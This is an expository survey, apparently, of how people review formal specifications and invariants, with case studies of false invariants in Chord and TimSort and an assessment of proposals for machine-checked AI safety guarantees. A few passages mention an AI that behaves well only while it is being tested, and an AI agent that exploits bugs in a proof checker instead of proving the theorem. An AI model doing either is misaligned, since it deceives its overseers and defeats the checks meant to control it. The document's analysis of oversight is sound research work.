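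Students' trouble with incomplete operations is especially relevant to safety. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think that students read the specifications as if they were programs, in which a variable keeps its old value unless a statement changes it. But if a Z specification of a robot's move doesn't mention the door, the door may be open or closed afterwards. Some of Greenman's students made the same assumption about lights and locomotives, and many of Mannila's students left out of their invariants a property that the program never changes. Students in all three settings seem to assume the missing condition. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer advise writers of specifications to state what an operation does in every case, which would also help reviewers.

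### Why people approve unsafe specifications

Siu and colleagues offer several explanations for acceptance bias from older psychology. Peter Wason found in 1959 that people take longer to process negative statements than positive ones, so people may avoid negative statements to save effort. People also tend to prefer the status quo, which would favour leaving a proposed specification as it is. And they often satisfice, Herbert Simon's term for settling on the first option that seems good enough. In the capture-the-flag game, a participant who satisficed would imagine one winning plan, see that the specification allows it, and answer "valid".

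Satisficing fits the results best. It predicts correct answers on valid specifications, where any allowed plan a person imagines will win, and errors on specifications that allow both winning and losing plans. Siu and colleagues observed this pattern. Satisficing also fits Hurley's experiment, in which people drew plans that satisfied the specifications and then wrongly approved them. However, neither experiment measured how many plans people considered, so this remains a plausible interpretation.

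Misreading could produce the same pattern, since most of the common errors make a specification seem stronger than it is. If misread symbols were the main cause, the English text should have helped, but it didn't help significantly. People can misread English too, for instance by taking "between steps 0 and 20" to mean "throughout the game". Satisficing and misreading probably both contribute, and they need different remedies. Training in temporal logic might prevent misreading, but a reader who understands every symbol can still stop looking after finding one plan that works.

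Siu and colleagues also reanalysed Greenman's data on whether a given run satisfies a given formula. People did much better on this task. They were significantly more often right than wrong in every case except for runs that violated the formula in one of the three groups. This exception is a slight sign of the same bias in people with training, although judging a single run doesn't require searching for a losing plan.

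### Novices, low stakes and little training

Most participants in the two Lincoln Laboratory experiments were novices, who would not be chosen to approve a dangerous plan. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) suggests that novices can do better with a good interface. People with no training in logic used one to ask questions about the behaviour of a simulated car, and they were good at forming and interpreting simple temporal queries. Even so, some of them did not understand the constraints on the car's path and usually ignored them, and a reviewer who did that would miss the conditions meant to keep a plan safe.

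Experts did not do much better than novices, which weakens the objection about novices. Siu's experts scored only somewhat higher, and in Hurley's study familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference, although only seven participants were very familiar with them. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts usually build specifications rather than try to break them, so their experience may not prepare them for this task.

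The stakes were also low. Siu's participants received $5, plus 67 cents for each correct answer and a chance at a $25 bonus for the best score. A wrong approval cost them no more than a wrong rejection. In real life, a person who approves a specification that leads to an accident may lose a job or face a lawsuit. That fear might make reviewers more careful, but it might also lead them to reject safe specifications. No experiment has tested which effect would be larger.

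The most serious objection is that participants had too little practice, since they learned the notation, the game and the task in a single session. Hurley and colleagues note that the best evidence for active learning comes from courses that last a semester or longer, so a few weeks of drawing trajectories might help where one session did not. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's results also suggest that two months of teaching make a real difference to how well students read specifications, though their students never had to decide whether a specification was sufficient.

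However, the task was much easier than a real review. The grid was small, the opponents never moved, and the researchers told everyone exactly what counted as winning. Because winning has a precise definition, software could have decided every case. The researchers used the game to stand in for intentions that people can't fully write down, such as completing a task without alarming a cyclist. A reviewer with such an intention would have to work out what it requires while also checking whether the specification ensures it.

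### Showing people cases instead of formulas

Hurley's participants sometimes found a better strategy by themselves. One wrote, "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If even such a robot could not reach an opponent, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. Someone using this strategy checks whether the specification prevents failure, so they can't stop at the first plan that works. Hurley and colleagues recommend training people to look for such cases, and wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally, would be better reviewers than experts in logic. No one in either experiment was chosen for their skill at finding loopholes.

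A machine could also find the cases. STL can be used to calculate by how much a plan satisfies a specification. If the specification requires a distance of one metre from every obstacle, a plan that keeps 1.1 metres away satisfies it only narrowly. Hurley and colleagues propose generating a variety of plans that only just satisfy a specification and showing them to the reviewer. Siu and colleagues suggest a simpler method, showing the reviewer several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that the reviewer can't approve them all.

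The newest work, *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026), combines these ideas in a tool called PICK. A language model turns an English description into several candidate formulas. PICK then looks for cases that some candidates accept and others reject, and the user says which cases are acceptable. PICK eliminates a candidate after two votes against it. If no candidate survives, the user learns that either the formulas or the request needs more thought.

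*Eventually, Understanding* gives an example in which the red light should be on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. Two of the candidates are:

```
A:  r and F(G(not r))
B:  (not r) U (r and X(G(not r)))
```

Candidate A requires the light to be on at the start and eventually to go off for good. Candidate B requires the light to be on in exactly one state. The run off, on, off, off, … satisfies only B, and the run on, on, off, off, … satisfies only A. A person who accepts the first run and rejects the second has ruled out A without reading either formula.

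Prasad and colleagues found that PICK made users significantly more accurate with access-control policies and regular expressions (patterns for matching text). In the LTL study, people with essentially no knowledge of the logic did as well as people with training. They typically needed eight classifications to choose among three candidates and 13 to choose among nine.

Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, present a similar tool called ARTEMIS for safety-critical systems such as aircraft. They argue that checking a formula by reading it can be as hard as writing it. For a requirement to warn when a sensor limit is exceeded, the candidate formulas might include one that applies only the first time the limit is exceeded and one that applies every time. ARTEMIS shows the user short runs that involve only the variables in the part of the requirement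 in question. Each judgment the user makes about a run eliminates about half of the remaining candidates, so 16 candidates require about four judgments, where an older method could need 15.

With these tools, people judge a few individual plans, which they do much more reliably than judging every possible plan at once. But the tools choose those plans by looking for differences between the candidate specifications. Suppose the grid game has only two candidates, one requiring the robot to avoid the opponent until step 20 and the other until step 25. The tool might show a plan in which the robot passes beside the opponent at step 23. If the reviewer rejects it, that counts against the first candidate. The second candidate can then win, although it allows the robot to pass beside the opponent at step 28. Both candidates allow that plan, so a search for differences between them need not show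 it.

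## Published invariants that turned out to be false

Some false invariants in published protocols have gone unnoticed for a decade or more. Designers of such protocols have months, and other experts read their work before and after publication, whereas most people in the experiments on judging invariants and specifications had little training and a few minutes for each statement. The best-documented case is Chord, a protocol for storing data across many computers without a central server.

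### Chord's ring of nodes

Each computer, or node, in a Chord network has a number calculated from its internet address. The nodes form a ring in numerical order, with the lowest number following the highest. Every node keeps a successor list of the next few nodes on the ring. The first entry is the node's successor, and the rest are spares in case the successor fails. The node also records its predecessor.

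Nodes can join or fail at any moment. A new node starts as an appendage, meaning it points to the ring but nothing on the ring points to it. Each node runs a few small repair routines on its own schedule. In one, the node looks up its successor's predecessor and, if that node is closer than the current successor, makes it the new successor. New nodes enter the ring this way. Other routines replace a dead successor with the next live entry in the list and refresh the spares by copying from the successor's own list.

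The guarantee is that if nodes stop joining and failing for long enough, these routines will correct every pointer, so that any node can reach any other. This is possible only if four properties hold at all times:

- There is at least one ring.
- There is at most one ring.
- The nodes on the ring are in numerical order.
- Every appendage leads to the ring.

If any of these properties fails, the routines can't restore it, and some nodes permanently lose contact with others.

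The 2001 paper that introduced Chord claimed "provable correctness" for it. A year later, *Analysis of the Evolution of Peer-to-Peer Systems*, by Liben-Nowell, Balakrishnan and Karger, listed properties that a Chord network should keep as nodes join and leave. *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* (Zave, 2016) reports that the 2001 paper was the fourth-most-cited paper in computer science for several years and won a "test of time" award in 2011. In 2012, Zave's *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* gave counterexamples to all seven properties that she took the designers to be claiming as invariants.

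### Three nodes join and then fail

One of her counterexamples begins with a perfect ring of three nodes, numbered 0, 18 and 40, each with a successor list of two entries. Nodes 5, 21 and 49 join the ring, and then all three fail before the old nodes have updated the backup entries in their lists.

| Node | List at the start | List after the three nodes join | Successor after they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
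| 0 | 18, 40 | 5, 40 | 40 |
| 18 | 40, 0 | 21, 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0, 18 | 49, 18 | 18 |

When node 5 joins, node 0 replaces 18 with 5 as the first entry in its list and keeps 40 as the second, so 18 is no longer in the list. When 5 fails, node 0 moves to its second entry and points to 40. The other two nodes do the same, and the ring now runs from 0 to 40 to 18 and back to 0, which is out of order.

The repair routines can't fix this. Once the nodes have updated their predecessors, node 0 queries node 40 for node 40's predecessor. The reply is 0, so node 0 changes nothing. The other two nodes also get replies that lead to no change.

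If the ring starts with only two nodes, the same sequence of events splits it into two separate rings. Each node's spare is the node itself, so after the newcomers fail, each old node points to itself.

Liben-Nowell and colleagues knew that a ring could be out of order in a way that the ordinary repairs would not fix. They called such a network "loopy", drew an example, and argued that a network that did not start out loopy would never become so. They also designed a slower repair routine in case one did.

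Their theorem is only that the properties survive "with high probability", not that they hold in every reachable state. It applies when failures are random and the number of nodes that fail within a certain period is at most half the number the network started with. Three failures in a ring that started with three nodes exceed that limit, so this counterexample doesn't refute the theorem. Zave deliberately set the probabilistic claims aside, and she had to reword several ambiguous properties before a machine could check them. She tested two versions of the protocol. All seven properties fail in the 2001 version, and the 2002 version preserves only the property that appendages stay connected to the ring.

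These qualifications don't make the protocol correct as advertised. A guarantee that holds with high probability in a large network gives little assurance about a network of three nodes, and every large network that starts from a single node passes through that size. The original protocol started from a single node, which causes another problem that Zave found only after her first paper. Suppose the first node is 48, and nodes 62 and 37 join it. Each new node has no other node to list, so it fills both places in its list with 48. If 48 then fails, 62 and 37 can't find each other.

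The 2002 theorem covers both joins and failures, so Zave was a little harsh to say, in the lecture slides *Lightweight Modeling in Promela/Spin and Alloy* (2010), that the only original "proof" covered nodes joining without failures. But the argument for the theorem is a prose sketch, and Zave suspected that such informal reasoning encourages people to believe that a complex system will behave as they expect.

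### Four years of searching for the real invariant

Finding the errors was easier than finding an invariant that worked. Zave used Alloy, the model finder from the experiments on feedback, which can check every small network that fits a description. When she proposed an invariant, Alloy produced a counterexample to induction, and she had to guess what it meant. She strengthened the invariant to exclude the state before the step if that state looked impossible, or weakened it to allow the state after the step if that one looked harmless. Zave reports that repeating this process sometimes never converged.

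Zave had to find a real run that led from the starting state to the violation. A typical run had about 20 events, but Alloy could search only runs of fewer than five. She therefore worked backwards from the violation by hand and used Alloy to confirm each run she constructed.

The obvious candidate invariants failed. One combined the four necessary properties with two sensible conditions, that successor lists contain no duplicates and that their entries are in order. Consider a ring of nodes 3, 20, 31 and 52, with node 45 as an appendage that points to 20. Node 52 lists 3 and then 45. This state satisfies all six conditions, but if node 3 fails, 45 becomes node 52's successor and the ring runs 52, 45, 20, 31, which is out of order.

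Zave (2015), in *How to Make Chord Correct*, examined two further conditions and found states that also broke the enlarged invariant. She could not tell whether the network could ever reach those states, so she did not know whether the invariant was false or merely too weak. A program that explores all reachable states might have settled this, but it could not finish even a simplified model with five nodes. An expert with good tools could not resolve the same ambiguity that had confused students whose proofs failed.

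The invariant in her 2015 paper needed the extra assumption that a few nodes stay in the network forever. She wrote that there was strong evidence this condition was necessary, partly because she had long searched for an alternative without success. A year later she had an invariant that did not require it.

### An invariant that doesn't mention a ring

The new invariant depends on the idea of a principal node. Take any node together with its successor list, and read the numbers in order around the ring. If two neighbouring entries have node 30 between them, as 29 and 34 do, the list skips node 30. A node is principal if nobody's list skips it. With r standing for the length of the successor lists, the invariant in Zave's 2016 paper has two parts:

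- Every successor list contains at least one live node.
- At least r + 1 nodes are principal.

In the example with nodes 0, 18 and 40, r is 2, so the network needs three principal nodes. At the start all three nodes are principal. After 5, 21 and 49 have joined, none of the six is, because node 0's list jumps from 5 to 40 and skips 18 and 21, node 18's list skips 40 and 49, and node 40's list skips 0 and 5. The invariant is therefore false, which reveals the danger while the ring is still in perfect order and all four necessary properties still hold.

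In Zave's corrected protocol, a node that adopts a new successor immediately copies the successor's list. Node 0 would then list 5 and 18, so it would not skip 18.

The invariant keeps duplicates out of the lists. A node and its list together have r + 1 entries, or three in the example. If a number appeared twice, the entries from one appearance to the next would go all the way around the ring. They can't skip a principal node, so they would include every one. There are at least r principal nodes besides the repeated node, so counting its two appearances, there would be at least r + 2 entries, one too many. Similar arguments show that the lists are in order and that the four necessary properties hold.

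In *It Takes a Village*, which Zave co-wrote, Basin, Foster and colleagues (2025) remark that the originally claimed properties do not resemble the true invariant. The claimed properties describe what a healthy network looks like. The true invariant doesn't mention a ring or an appendage, and a network with millions of nodes may rely on as few as three to six principal nodes. A reviewer would probably find the claimed properties more convincing because their purpose is obvious. The true invariant takes one sentence to state, but a reader can't tell from that sentence why it protects the ring.

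The invariant also depends on assumptions that the sentence leaves out. Zave proves that joins and repairs never turn a principal node into an ordinary one. But if exactly r + 1 nodes are principal and one of them fails, the second part of the invariant becomes false. She answers that a mature network has far more principal nodes than it needs, and that operators can monitor a small network until it is large enough. The first part rests on a similar assumption, that no failure ever leaves a node without a live successor. The invariant is inductive in the strict sense only if the allowed steps exclude these failures. A reviewer would have to judge whether real networks reliably avoid them.

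### What the model and the informal proof each contributed

Zave's 2016 paper has two proofs. One is an Alloy check of all networks with successor lists of up to three entries and up to nine possible nodes. The other is an ordinary mathematical argument, written for people, that applies to networks of any size.

Alloy helped Zave mostly by keeping her from trying to prove false statements. She says that without exploring the model at length, she could not have discovered that the obvious invariants were insufficient, or found a sufficient one. Alloy also guarded against mistakes in the long informal proof. But its search shows only that a statement holds in every small case, not why. She found the final, simpler invariant while looking for a general argument to explain what Alloy had confirmed.

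Only the informal proof covers rings of more than nine nodes. Zave considers this a small gap. With two entries per list, she found many new counterexamples when she went from five nodes to six, but no more beyond six. This is reasonable evidence for a structure as regular as a ring, although it comes from her own draft models.

In *Analyzing the Fundamental Liveness Property of the Chord Protocol*, Brunel, Chemouil and Tawa (2018) used a tool that can check directly whether a small network always recovers. They found corner cases in earlier work, showed that the protocol described there was not correct, and produced a version for which their tool found no counterexample. They also identified conditions that the order of repairs must meet for the protocol to be correct. *Mechanically Verifying the Fundamental Liveness Property of the Chord Protocol* describes a provably correct version as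 tricky to come up with.

### Did the errors in Chord matter?

Critics told Zave that the flaws were either so obvious that every programmer fixed them or so improbable that they never caused trouble. In *How to Make Chord Correct*, the slides for a talk, Zave calls the first claim false because some published implementations still contained the original flaws. She answers the second by asking how anyone could know, since the probability of a failure depends on each implementation's timing and people who run distributed systems often can't find out why something failed.

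David Wetherall, who wrote the public review printed with her 2012 paper, thought it unclear whether the flaws played a significant role in practice. Working systems must survive worse faults than the ones in the model, he reasoned, and may have other ways to deal with a broken ring, such as restarting isolated nodes. Neither of them had data on real failures. Developers at Amazon credited the Chord work with persuading them to use formal methods on their own systems.

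### The rule behind TimSort

Tim Peters wrote the sorting program TimSort for Python in 2002, and Java, Android and others later adopted it. TimSort divides an array into runs, which are stretches that are already in order, and merges them into longer ones. It keeps a list of the lengths of the runs it has yet to merge, with the newest at the end.

Every length in this list is supposed to be greater than the next one and greater than the sum of the next two. If this holds, the lengths grow so quickly from the end of the list towards the beginning that the list stays short, and 39 places are enough for the largest array that Java allows. Java therefore reserved a fixed 40 places for the list.

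After adding a new run, the program compares the last three lengths, C, D and E. If C is not greater than D + E, it merges D with the shorter of its two neighbours. Otherwise, if D is not greater than E, it merges D and E. It repeats this until neither condition applies. Java's code has the comment "Invariant is established" at the point where the loop stops.

De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, give a list for which the comment is wrong:

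| Step | Lengths | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new run | 120, 80, 25, 20 | the rule holds everywhere |
| New run of 30 | 120, 80, 25, 20, 30 | 25 is less than 20 + 30, so it merges 25 and 20 |
| After the merge | 120, 80, 45, 30 | 80 exceeds 45 + 30, and 45 exceeds 30, so it stops |

But 120 is less than 80 + 45, which is 125. The merge made the third length larger, which broke the rule for the first length, and the program doesn't check that one again.

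A single violation does no harm, but the program crashes if an array produces enough of them for the list to outgrow its space. De Gouw and colleagues constructed an array of 67,108,864 elements that needed 41 places in the list, one more than Java had reserved, and the program stopped with an error. Ordinary testing would probably not have produced such an array. Android's version reserved less space for medium-sized arrays and could fail on a suitably constructed array of 65,536 elements.

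### How a proof attempt exposed the bug

After verifying Java versions of two simpler sorting programs, counting sort and radix sort, the researchers chose TimSort as a harder challenge for KeY, the Java verifier that Runge's students used. They were not looking for this bug. TimSort had a history of errors, but its maintainers had reported them fixed.

To prove that the program never runs out of space, they had to prove that the list always has a free place when a new run arrives. This depends on the rule, so they also had to prove that the merging routine restores the rule for the whole list, but the routine restores it only for the last three entries. A reader of the code can easily assume that the rule holds throughout the list because it holds for the entries just checked, and the comment reflects the same assumption, but a prover requires an argument for every entry.

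De Gouw and colleagues proposed two repairs. One makes the program check the last four lengths instead of the last three. In the example, the repaired program continues merging because 120 is less than 80 + 45. The list becomes 120, 80, 75, then 120, 155, and finally a single run of 275. Checking four lengths is enough because a merge can newly break the rule only for an entry near the end of the list. With this change, the intended rule is true whenever the routine finishes. The researchers used KeY to prove that the repaired program always finishes without such an error, but they did not prove that it sorts the array.

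Even then, the rule could not serve as the invariant everywhere, because adding or merging runs temporarily breaks it near the end of the list. The invariant that every routine preserves is therefore weaker for the last four entries.

The other repair was to reserve more space and leave the merging routine unchanged. Java's maintainers chose this repair and enlarged the space from 40 places to 49. They had dealt with an earlier bug report in much the same way, by raising the space for medium-sized arrays from 19 places to 24. Python, Android and the other affected projects changed the routine instead. Android used its own variant, which the researchers also verified.

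De Gouw and colleagues disliked this repair because it treated the symptom and left the rule false in Java's version. They wrote that they did not know how to formulate a correct invariant for that version. The new size came from a worst-case calculation done on paper, which no machine had checked.

The list could grow longer than that calculation allowed, so Java's sorting routine could still crash. Nicolas Auger, Vincent Jugé, Cyril Nicaud and Carine Pivoteau discovered this while analysing the program's speed in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (2018). Java's maintainers then changed the merging routine, as the other projects had done three years earlier.

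The same researchers found one false belief about TimSort and introduced another through a mistaken paper calculation. Their machine-checked repair held up. This is only one case, but it separates the effect of machine checking from that of the researchers' ability better than most comparisons do, because the people and the program were the same.

### A correct program with a false comment

Java sorts arrays of plain numbers with a different program, dual-pivot quicksort. After the discovery in TimSort, Bernhard Beckert, Jonas Schiffl, Peter Schmitt and Mattias Ulbrich examined dual-pivot quicksort with KeY. In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct* (2017), they proved that the program sorts correctly but showed that a loop invariant in its comments is false.

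Quicksort picks an element as a pivot, moves smaller elements to its left and larger ones to its right, and then sorts each side the same way. Dual-pivot quicksort normally uses two pivots but sometimes only one. In the version at the time, a comment on the one-pivot loop stated that every element beyond a marker called "great" was larger than the pivot.

The array 3, 5 is enough to show the steps, although Java would use this loop only on much longer arrays. The pivot is 3, and "great" starts at the last position. The loop leaves the 3 where it is and moves on to the 5, which belongs on the right. It then moves "great" left past every element larger than the pivot, so "great" passes the 5 and stops at the 3. The loop swaps the two elements and moves "great" one more place to the left. The array is now 5, 3, and both elements are to the right of "great". One of them equals the pivot, so the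 comment is false.

The result is still correct, because every element beyond the marker is at least as large as the pivot, and the program next sorts that part into 3, 5. Those elements only have to be "at least as large" for the sort to work, but the comment describes them as "larger".

No test of the program's output could reveal this error, but it could still mislead a programmer who relied on the comment to make a change, for example by skipping a comparison with the pivot. A reviewer therefore can't infer that an invariant is true because the system it describes works well. TimSort had also sorted correctly for nearly everyone for years, even though its stated invariant was false.

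### Famous errors give no error rate

These cases show that experts can publish a false invariant and that many others can use or cite the work for ten years without correcting it. They don't show how often this happens, because each case became known through its failure. The stories would be the same whether researchers had found three false invariants among five published ones they checked or among a thousand.

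Estimating how often published invariants are false would require choosing them without knowing whether they were true, checking them all, and reporting every result. Researchers came closest to this when they used KeY to examine four sorting programs. Counting sort and radix sort passed, TimSort could crash, and dual-pivot quicksort had a false comment. We can't conclude that half of such programs have a false invariant, because De Gouw and colleagues chose TimSort for being complicated, widely used and previously faulty, and their findings led to the work on dual-pivot quicksort.

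Selection can also make errors seem rarer than they are, because it leaves out false invariants that nobody has found. There may be many of these where violations seldom have visible effects. For example, TimSort crashed in Java only on unusual arrays of millions of elements, and a lost node in a Chord network might look like any other network problem.

The long delay also doesn't show how good readers are at detecting errors. Thousands of people cited the Chord paper, but most of them probably wanted its design or performance results and never tried to verify the properties. Some of the violations need only three nodes, so a determined reader could have found them with pencil and paper. We don't know whether many readers looked and missed them or hardly anyone looked. The experiments in which programmers judged machine-written postconditions are better evidence of how well people detect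 errors, because every participant had to give a verdict and the researchers knew the right answers.

The details of the errors are more informative than their number. Students' mistakes suggested that experts might also omit a bound or overlook a starting state. TimSort's check stopped one entry too early, and Chord started with a network too small to fill its lists with different nodes. Both errors fit that expectation, but two selected cases can't show that experts' errors are typically of this kind.

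The methods used to find these errors also limit which kinds could become well known. Zave compared the claimed properties with a formal model, and the teams that used KeY compared a stated rule with the code. Neither comparison can reveal an invariant that supports the wrong guarantee, so the absence of that error from the best-known cases isn't evidence that experts avoid it.

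## Proposals that leave the proof to a machine and the property to a person

Zave needed about four years to find an invariant that makes Chord correct. Some AI safety researchers want to leave that kind of work to an AI. In their proposals, the AI supplies a plan, an invariant, and a proof that the invariant holds and implies the guarantee. A small program checks the proof, so people have to approve only the specification and the world model, a mathematical description of how the plan's steps affect the world.

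### From a blog post to a government programme

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, published in December 2022 by the software engineer David Dalrymple (davidad), is an early version of the idea. It proposes separating three jobs: modelling the world and finding out what people want, planning with that model, and acting. AI services would draft the model and help people express their wishes in its formal language, and people would review the drafts much as programmers review code. A machine would prove how well a plan does in the model, and representatives of the people affected would decide whether to go ahead.

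davidad doesn't expect anyone to write down everything that people value. He hopes for a cautious property that rules out the worst outcomes and secures a minimum of good ones, and he compares such properties to laws, which draw clear lines around a few definitely bad things.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this into a framework with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a guarantee that the AI system, or its output, meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be, for example, an invariant with its proof or a proven limit on the probability of harm. The framework ranks specifications from 0 to 7, where 7 would cover everything people might want. Specifications that an AI writes and people audit part by part are at level 5.

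Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. According to its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that AI can do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without the programme's help. ARIA also made cybersecurity the programme's top priority and dropped a planned funding call for projects that control physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk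 models might not become openly available.

Nora Ammann has since taken over the programme from davidad, who is now an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now concentrates on tools for modelling and proof, and on making society more resilient. The human part of the original division of labour has nevertheless become more important. Ammann expects that as machines take over the proofs, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. She wants tools that help people audit these, for instance by pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions, but the thesis presents such tools as still to be developed.

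### Three servers that need servicing

A small plan shows what each party would do. An online shop keeps its orders on three servers, A, B and C, and technicians have to service all three while the shop stays open. A planner proposes to service them in turn and gives two rules:

```
take down a server:   only if all three are up
bring back a server:  only if it is down
```

The planner's invariant is "at least two servers are up". All three are up at the start. A server can go down only when all three are up, which leaves two, and bringing one back raises the number. Every allowed step from a state with at least two servers up therefore leads to another such state, so the invariant is inductive. It would not be inductive if a server could go down whenever at least two were up, because a step could then leave only one.

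If the guarantee is also that at least two servers are up, the invariant is sufficient. A checker would accept the proof, and most reviewers would probably find the property sensible.

Now suppose the shop stores each new order on every server that is up, and a server that comes back does not receive the orders it missed. The next table shows which orders each server holds, with brackets around any server that is down.

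| Event | A | B | C | Servers up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A goes down | (1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Order 2 arrives | (1) | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| A comes back | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| B goes down | 1 | (1, 2) | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Order 3 arrives | 1, 3 | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| B comes back | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| C goes down | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | (1, 2, 3) | 2 |

At least two servers are up in every row, as the planner proved. But at the end, neither of the two running servers has all three orders. A customer whose request reaches A will find that order 2 doesn't exist.

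The shop needed a different property, such as "at least two servers are up and complete", where a complete server holds every order. The original plan violates this as soon as B goes down, because only C is then up and complete. To repair the plan, the technicians must copy the missing orders to each returning server, and take a server down only if all three are up and complete.

The new property is inductive under the repaired rules. Taking a server down reduces the number of running, complete servers from three to two. Bringing a server back or copying orders can't reduce that number. A new order reaches every running server, so the complete ones stay complete.

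The planner's original model cannot express this better property because it records only whether each server is up. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to be detailed enough to express the specification. But a reviewer who receives three on/off variables and a sentence about them sees no mention of orders, and has to think of them without help.

### When a machine can decide inductiveness

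The original model has eight states, and four of them have at least two servers up. The rules allow six steps from those four states. Any of the three servers can go down when all are up, and when one is down, it can come back. A machine can check all six steps. The same method works in principle for any model with finitely many states, though a large one may take too much time or memory to check.

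Models with unlimited numbers or data are harder to check. If the formulas only add and compare whole numbers, some procedures always reach an answer. If they also multiply unknown numbers together, no procedure can settle every case, so the game engine described by Walter and colleagues needed an "unknown" category.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (Yueyang Feng and Ilya Sergey, 2026) reports that the solvers behind tools like Dafny settle typical questions about arithmetic, fixed-size arrays and list equality in milliseconds. In Lean's richer logic, many questions about recursive functions and list operations are just beyond what solvers can do automatically, so a person or an AI has to write the proof.

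These limits matter less if the planner must supply the proof. The checker then only has to confirm that each line of the proof follows from earlier ones, not decide whether the invariant is inductive. Given enough time, it can always check a finished proof. A reviewer who receives no proof doesn't know whether the invariant is false, true but too weak, or inductive with a proof that nobody has found. Under the proposal, the plan doesn't go ahead in any of these cases.

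### Trusting the checker

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that people need to understand only the checker, which can be as short as a few hundred lines of code. They say finding a proof is much harder than checking one, just as finding a needle in a haystack is much harder than confirming that it is a needle.

Recent experience with Lean qualifies this a little, because its kernel, the component that checks proofs, had soundness bugs that could let it accept a proof of something false. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, links to his August 2026 analyses of such bugs and notes that AI agents are very effective at finding them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that some people feared an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the proof, though he has not seen an agent try this without being asked.

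Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, assuming a standard set theory is consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so people still rely partly on that kernel. Another kernel is a translation of con-leche into a different programming language, meant to protect against errors in the software that runs con-leche. An error would now have to get past several differently built checkers to do harm.

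These kernels have already checked a proof too long for a person to check by reading. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, published in November 2026, at about 17 million lines, and Breitner reports that mathematicians checked it with con-leche.

A reviewer who accepts such a proof still does not understand why the theorem is true. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority. That may be acceptable for approving a plan, since the reviewer only needs to know that the theorem is true. But if the plan changes even slightly, a reviewer who doesn't know what the proof depended on needs a new one.

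### Why a checked proof does not validate the model

The checker works only with formulas and cannot check whether they describe the world correctly. The shop's model contains no step in which a server crashes. If B crashes while A is down for servicing, only C is left, yet the proof remains valid because it covers only the steps in the model. The proof also remains valid if "up" in the model doesn't match what the monitoring system reports as up. Ammann also notes that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question and not another one.

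More science doesn't remove the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells, which people have to measure.

They suggest including doubts about the model in the calculation. Suppose that at each of n steps, the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε. A plan that provably meets its specification in the model then meets it in reality with a probability of at least

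(1 − ε)^n.

For a plan with 1,000 steps, an ε of one in 1,000 gives 37 percent, while an ε of one in 100,000 gives 99 percent. A long plan therefore needs a very accurate model. The checker can confirm the arithmetic, but someone still has to estimate ε from evidence about the world.

People can also allow for ignorance by including in the model every possibility they can't rule out. The shop's model could let any server crash at any time, but then no plan could guarantee that two stay up. If it allows at most one crash at a time, taking one of the three servers down for service can still leave only one running, so the shop would need a fourth server or a weaker guarantee. A more cautious model makes a proof more trustworthy but reduces what anyone can prove.

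### The case for the proposal

Testing an AI system can reveal failures but can't show that none remain. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. A proof covers every case in the model, including ones no tester would think of. davidad argues that people who rely on proofs don't need to know why a system might misbehave, whether from deception, a misunderstood goal or something else, because the proof rules out the behaviour itself, as far as the specification describes it.

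People can also use a planner that they don't trust. In davidad's design, clever AI heuristics may speed up the search for a proof but can't affect whether the result is correct. He thinks that if one of his main hypotheses is wrong, people will find out before deployment, so the attempt would end in "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That seems right if the failure is a missing proof. But nobody would detect the failure in the shop's plan this way, because the proof succeeds.

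The proposal looks best where the property is narrow and people can state it precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that can't produce certain pathogens. Ammann cites a programme by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. These examples support machine-checked proofs of well-understood security properties, but specialists had worked out in advance what the components should do, so they don't show that people could approve a property for an unfamiliar plan.

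### Objections and replies

davidad's post has a discussion beneath it that raises several of the main difficulties. One comment observes that people judge formal statements poorly even when these are only a few hundred lines long, and asks why they shouldn't judge the plan directly. The reply is that people's direct judgments of outcomes are inconsistent, and their judgments of plans more so. davidad also hopes that the right formal description will turn out to be surprisingly short, and cites Google, where at least three people have reviewed every one of several billion lines of code.

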